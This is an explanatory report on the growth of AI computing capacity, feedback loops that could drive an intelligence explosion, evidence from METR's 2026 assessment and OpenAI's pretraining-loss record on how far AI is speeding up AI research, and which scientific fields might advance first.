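No real laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Its newer, lower estimate is that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 surged. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

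Global AI compute totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If it keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it will approach 40 million by January 2027.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 calculations. Developers now publish little about their training compute, so there have probably been larger runs since.

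If training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply of compute grows 2.6-fold, they need almost twice the share of the world's chips every year. An H100 typically performs about 4×10^14 calculations a second in training, so 15 million of them could repeat Grok 4's training in about a day, and about 1% of them could do it in three months. A share that nearly doubles every year would take about seven years to grow from 1% to 100%, though a single company would run out of its own chips sooner.

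Spending on compute at the leading laboratories is also growing faster than the world's supply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The two companies must therefore be taking a larger share of the world's chips, paying more for them, or both.

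### What limits the supply

Chip factories take years to build, so most of the chips that AI companies can buy in the next two years will come from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. But output can still rise quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Each chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so the total computing capacity shipped doubled.

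The stock of chips would keep growing even if yearly output levelled off. If output had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips would make up about 60% of the stock. Adding the same number each year from then on would enlarge the stock by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

To make an AI chip, a packaging plant has to join a finished processor to stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of either packaging or memory can delay the chips. AI companies can get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Once AI companies have taken most of the supply, memory for AI can grow only as fast as total production, which also depends on new factories.

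Power is the next constraint. In January the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI compared AI's total power capacity that month to New York State's peak demand, about 30 gigawatts. A utility can take years to connect a site that draws as much power as a city, and developers who don't want to wait have to install their own generators.

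More efficient chips ease this problem a little. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has improved by about 40% a year.

Once a site has power and chips, construction can be quick. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 less than six months later. But large sites are expensive. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion.

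The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) warns that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. A company whose investment outgrows the cash from its operations has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

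Local opposition can stop a data centre that has everything else it needs. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). The number of opposition groups had doubled to 833. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

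Those totals include delays, and outright cancellations are rarer. McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that community opposition ended 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments rejected seven of them and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The cancelled projects were worth an estimated $64 billion, about a third of what the five technology companies were investing each quarter. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because developers would have spent the money over several years and can try again elsewhere. So far, opposition has probably had more effect on where companies build than on how much, but it's growing quickly.

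### Three feedback loops

AI could eventually help overcome some of these limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build its successors. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, so the same factories produce better chips. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and also mine and transport the materials.

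The loops differ in how long an improvement takes to have an effect. New software needs at most a new training run of about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it makes little difference until factories have produced a lot of chips. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that matching the existing stock would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year. Better manufacturing equipment takes longer, since someone has to build and install the machines first. Increasing production usually requires new factories, which take years to build.

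They expect AI to take over the work in the same order. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, but much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from expert to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new idea there requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
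|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. AI would replace only the thinking part of that research, which lowers the return, but the return could fall far below five and still exceed one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots would add to that growth. With all three loops running, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90%. The percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

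Acceleration can also start from a slow pace. *The AI Industrial Explosion* used American data on purchases between industries to calculate that a fully automated economy could double in size in about a year without any other new technology. AI computing capacity already doubles faster than that because the AI industry is still small enough to draw money, memory and electricity from the rest of the economy. This would become harder as the industry grew.

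### How far the loops could go

Every loop must eventually hit physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated these limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note.

For software, they compared AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. They assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, based on the same increase from GPT-4 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a calculation is equally useful in both cases, the model is 100,000 times less efficient than a person, so software that matched human efficiency would gain five factors of ten. Software could also surpass human efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and learn much of what they know from poor material. Better data and learning algorithms might add another 4 to 12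 factors of ten, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The range of 4 to 12 is not much better than a guess, and the figure of 10^29 now looks too high. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they had reached only about 3×10^27 calculations when OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026. Using that figure instead of 10^29 would shrink the gap between the model and a person from 5 factors of ten to 3.5, and lower the midpoint to 11.5.

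The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Present chip designs could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, according to Epoch AI's analysis, which the authors cite. At 40% a year, that would last about 15 years. Beyond it lies Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3×10^20 erasures per joule. Assuming ten erasures per calculation, the ceiling is 3×10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so the remaining gain is

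3×10^19 / 10^13 = 3×10^6

or about 6.5 factors of ten. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

The limit on chip production is energy. Davidson and his co-authors calculated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and assumed that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or a little more than five factors of ten. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add nine more.

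Part of the first hundredfold increase has already happened. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts, so AI's capacity of 30 gigawatts is close to 1% of that. Only another 10- to 30-fold increase would fit within the 10–30% of world electricity use that the estimate allows. Growth beyond that would need a much larger energy supply.

Together, the limits allow effective compute to grow by about 13 factors of ten from software alone, 19 with better chips and 24 with more factories as well. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so software alone might yield about 13 years of progress at the recent pace, and better chips another six. Even large errors in these estimates would leave room for several years' worth of progress, but rising costs could stop it long before physical limits did.

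Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as now. They note that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double within days. This shows that matter can quickly organise itself into something that computes, but not that factories could make general-purpose chips at anything like that speed.

### The loop through money

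In another loop, which already operates, better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of this loop and the software loop add together, and AI progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1.

One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have raised research productivity by at most 9%, and the software loop alone would need 15%, so a rough calculation from their figures puts that loop's strength at about 0.6. Assuming compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and leaving out data, money could supply the missing 0.4 if each extra point raised a developer's compute budget by about 4%. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, so revenue growing at that rate would have risen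 by at least 7% a point, compared with the 4% needed for compute budgets.

This calculation suggests that a single company's combined loops could already be strong enough, but it overstates their strength. Some of the revenue came from customers who were just starting to use AI and would have paid for the older models. The calculation also assumes that more money buys proportionally more chips. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so some of the money only raises prices.

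*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops together across a whole economy. Progress in one field of research helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single loop could do so alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made output infinite within six years.

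*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, growth tails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. An economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to explode. The economists also acknowledge that physical constraints on building compute could slow everything down. This matters a lot for a six-year forecast, because a chip factory takes years to build.

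Basil Halperin, one of the four, argues in a forthcoming paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research, so developers could "run out of GDP" before any explosion begins. If the five technology companies' investment kept doubling every year from about $760 billion in 2026, it would pass $48 trillion in 2032, well above current annual US output. Investors would stop paying long before then unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

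In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. At 5%, an economy takes 14 years to double.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in 2025, to project that the company's compute would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halved, the time horizon would double every 262 days instead of the current 131. This assumption is based on laboratories that still depended on human researchers. In a fully automated laboratory, the time horizon could grow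 faster than the assumption implies if software improved quickly enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

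## How close are AI developers to it?

No developer has yet handed all of its AI research over to AI systems. How close the leading ones are depends on how much AI already speeds up their work and whether that effect is growing. Most of the evidence stays inside the companies, but outsiders got to see more than usual in November 2026, when METR reported on an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic and OpenAI released a record of its models' pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5.

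### METR's investigation at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

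METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that could be published comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not account for the choice of method, and when METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

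The estimate also depends on which models are included. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when recent unreleased models were added. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the trend had otherwise not changed.

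When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would mean 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

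Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the private case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

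METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, long before AI could do much research. The same thing could have happened again on a smaller scale. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of the one in 2024.

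The acceleration in AI capabilities may also be concentrated in a few subjects. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Work in those subjects can be checked automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, and work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. This matters less for self-improvement than for the economy, since a lot of AI research is programming, but AI research also involves choosing research directions, which is hard to check.

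METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement.

### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version.

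Suppose growing compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling the total would take four units per year. If compute still supplies only one, algorithms must supply the other three, which means improving three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people. If experiments and people have equal weight, as in the earlier formula for an automated laboratory, researchers must work nine times as fast, because √9 = 3.

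Cotra estimates that researchers are working four to nine times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. The speedup also has to keep growing, because a faster laboratory uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12. A tenfold speedup means that each researcher works ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because the larger group would duplicate one another's work.

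The calculation depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research output, so no speedup of researchers could have made algorithms improve three times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, experiments are either less of a bottleneck than the pessimists think or have become more informative. If the true acceleration is 1.4, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which researchers could achieve by working a little over three times as fast.

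Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because one large, lasting boost from AI tools would also speed up a laboratory's progress, and its pace would then level off. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The public part of METR's assessment does not measure the gain per point.

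### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is easier to inspect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and use the results to set shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, although this also helps competitors judge its progress.

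The measure is *log-perplexity*, another name for pretraining loss. A lower number means that the model predicts text better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

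*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for METR. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

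A sevenfold acceleration is striking, especially since each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers the loss by less than the one before. But pretraining had also improved quickly earlier, when people did the research. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the slower line falls in more than three and a half years. Pretraining then nearly stopped improving, so the later acceleration doesn't mean that OpenAI's AI systems have made research seven times as fast.

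*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.5, one of the 2026 models, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025. Some of the recent fall may therefore reflect OpenAI's return to pretraining after a long period of focusing on other work.

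The figures may also contain a measurement error. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. As a hypothetical example, if the new method divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would go from 0.91 to 1.01 per token. This would hide real progress in the middle of the record and make the later fall look more sudden. The test data are also limited in quantity and come from OpenAI's own codebase. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

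Even with these doubts, the recent fall from one model to the next is large, and changing tokens in 2024 cannot explain an improvement among the models of 2026. This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up this year, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason. OpenAI thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would be a better test of AI's role.

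### Code, speed and value

Developers more often report how much work AI does than how much it speeds up research, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but that share would be the same whether this made research ten times as fast or only saved people some typing.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and if it has half the weight and everything else stays the same, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If researchers supply half of research effort and experiments supply the rest, total effort rises by a factor of only √2.8, or about 1.7.

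Those figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research effort to about 1.45. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool they use once. These add lines of code without adding much to the research.

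People's own estimates of their productivity have a similar problem. In the METR trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were much weaker then and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the result doesn't show that AI slows Anthropic's engineers down today. But it does show that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, but neither that figure nor the more recent figure of 12 was measured.

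METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May. Respondents said AI made them about three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think even the value estimates are too high. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each year, the upward trend may be more reliable than the estimates themselves.

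*Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, reports that the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth a person's, the organisation would have 4.1 times the labour and, with experiments supplying half of research effort, about twice the effort. If an agent's day were worth a quarter of a person's, it would have 1.8 times the labour and 1.3 times the effort. The lower estimate may be closer because agents often needed help with longer tasks, but OpenAI has not published what an agent's day is worth.

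Total revenue can also give a false impression of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth sped up.

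### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for deciding when AI has dramatically sped up its progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Because the threshold measures pace, a laboratory could cross it while people still made every important decision.

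Anthropic's statements changed quickly over 2026. In its February risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that research could speed up a lot before anyone fully automated it, a possibility Anthropic's argument had missed. In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview still described the acceleration as well short of a doubling.

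By August the gap had narrowed, and Anthropic told METR more about it than it told the public. The public version of its new risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already.

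In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones. The rule allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. Cotra, who had read METR's public findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress.

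Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate, since investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding itself up. It also has reasons not to, because a misleading filing can lead to lawsuits and such an admission invites regulation. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's public wording in August was too cautious. Either way, outsiders have to take the company's word, or METR's, for evidence they cannot see.

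### Forecasts

Forecasts of full automation differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In one of the most direct forecasts, Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

Chan and colleagues make the narrower claim that tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They give no date for full automation, but think the possibility that it happens within the next few years should be taken seriously. Extrapolating METR's time horizon gives a similar date. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, in early 2028, after about five doublings. But a model at that level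 would still fail half of such projects, and the tasks used to measure the horizon have clearer goals than most research.

Others expect it sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude did 1% of the work with only high-level supervision in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% as early as January 2027. Even 100% on this measure would not be full automation, because someone would still be supervising.

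Surveys of people outside the companies give later dates or lower probabilities. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a large acceleration in AI progress a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave it 8%. METR wrote at the time that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". The trend that Chan and colleagues extend now implies a much shorter wait.

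In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much broader milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. These dates do not directly contradict Clark's forecast, because AI could take over AI research long before it mastered law, teaching and all the other occupations. But they are hard to reconcile with a rapid intelligence explosion soon afterwards, since superhuman AI researchers would presumably turn to those occupations next.

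The forecasters also had limited information, because both surveys came before METR's assessment, which surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who gave a late date in May might give an earlier one now, or might wait for evidence without Anthropic's redactions.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about when the last stage would come and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive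 growth than people at the frontier companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 researchers they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. The interviews give one reason to expect poor public evidence in future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reasons participants gave most often were that companies would want to stay ahead of competitors and save scarce compute for their own research.

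## Which fields would advance first, and why?

An AI system that mastered AI research might still be poor at other occupations. Models could then improve faster and faster while medicine, energy and most of the economy carried on much as before. How likely this is depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to other work, and on how much of that work is limited by something other than thinking.

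### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into *narrow* ones, which help improve algorithms, and *broad* ones, which produce economic output. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Self-improvement can therefore keep accelerating even if broad capabilities hardly rise and the economy barely changes.

Broad capabilities depend on the *pass-through*, the percentage by which they grow when algorithms improve by 1%. Let *s* be the combined strength of the feedback loops in AI research, so that algorithmic progress accelerates if *s* is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if

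s + p > 1

where *p* is the percentage change in the pass-through for each further 1% improvement in algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 1.2 and *p* is −0.3. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they are improving 2.5 times as fast as at the start. But the pass-through has fallen by three-quarters, so broad capabilities are growing at only 63% of their original rate.

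The pass-through might shrink because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas practical work may need data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though models improved enormously in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. The survey fits the idea of a narrow acceleration, but it fits slow adoption equally well, because firms gain nothing from capable models until they learn to use them.

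Favaro and Clark of Anthropic think systems that could automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and would begin to revolutionise other fields. They give no detailed argument for this, but a reasonable one is that AI researchers have to plan projects, write code, find faults and interpret noisy results, as most other scientists do.

There is also some evidence that skills carry over to new problems, though it comes from a field where answers are easy to check. The unit distance problem, which is about 80 years old, is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI made its breakthrough on the problem with a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

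Fields where work is easy to check may therefore advance first. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that separating AI research from everything else is a strong simplification, and think a narrow acceleration could plausibly include much of mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues say that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. They expect companies to automate AI research early because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies have the most data on.

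A narrow acceleration seems most plausible while AI does only the parts of AI research that have a clear score. A system that did all of the work would also have to choose research directions and judge ambiguous results, as biologists and engineers do. It might also work directly on making its progress broader. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either could quickly make narrow progress broad. Even then, the system would have to wait for cells to grow and for builders to finish a factory.

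### Five properties that set the pace

How fast a field could move depends on five factors. The first is how easily someone can check a result. Developers need automatic checks to train a model by trial and error, and people need some way to tell which of its results to trust. The second is how long an experiment takes. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but ten month-long experiments take ten months if each depends on the one before. The third is how much data already exists. The fourth is how much people or robots must build before a result is useful, and the fifth is how much approval the result needs from regulators, planners or customers.

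The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Field | Cost of checking a result | Length of an experiment | Existing data | What someone must build | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very low for a formal proof | Computing time only | Plentiful, and AI can make more | Almost nothing | None |
| Software | Low where tests exist | Seconds to days | Plentiful | Little beyond computers | Usually little |
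| Chemistry | Moderate | Hours to weeks | Uneven | Laboratories, then factories | Little for research, more for products |
| Robotics | Moderate | Minutes to days, less in simulation | Scarce compared with text | Robots and their parts | Moderate, more near the public |
| Energy | High | Months to years | Moderate | Power plants and grids | Extensive |
| Drug development | Very high | Up to years in patients | Scarce for effects in people | Laboratories and drug factories | Extensive |

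A field's good ratings cannot make up for a bad one if every project has to go through the slow step. Suppose a project takes one year of thinking and five years of experiments, construction and approval. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five years. If it instead needed five years of thinking and one year for the other steps, the same speedup would cut the total to just over one year.

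The ratings also don't show differences within fields. Much of chemistry is computation, and Cunningham and colleagues imagine early breakthroughs there that make new materials possible, alongside slow progress in messier fields. A field's ratings can change, for example if researchers develop a simulation accurate enough to replace some experiments, or if a government shortens its approval process.

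### Mathematics

Mathematics moved early, which is consistent with the importance the table gives these properties. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without an expert reading them. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own.

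OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000, or $200 per problem. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model also rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

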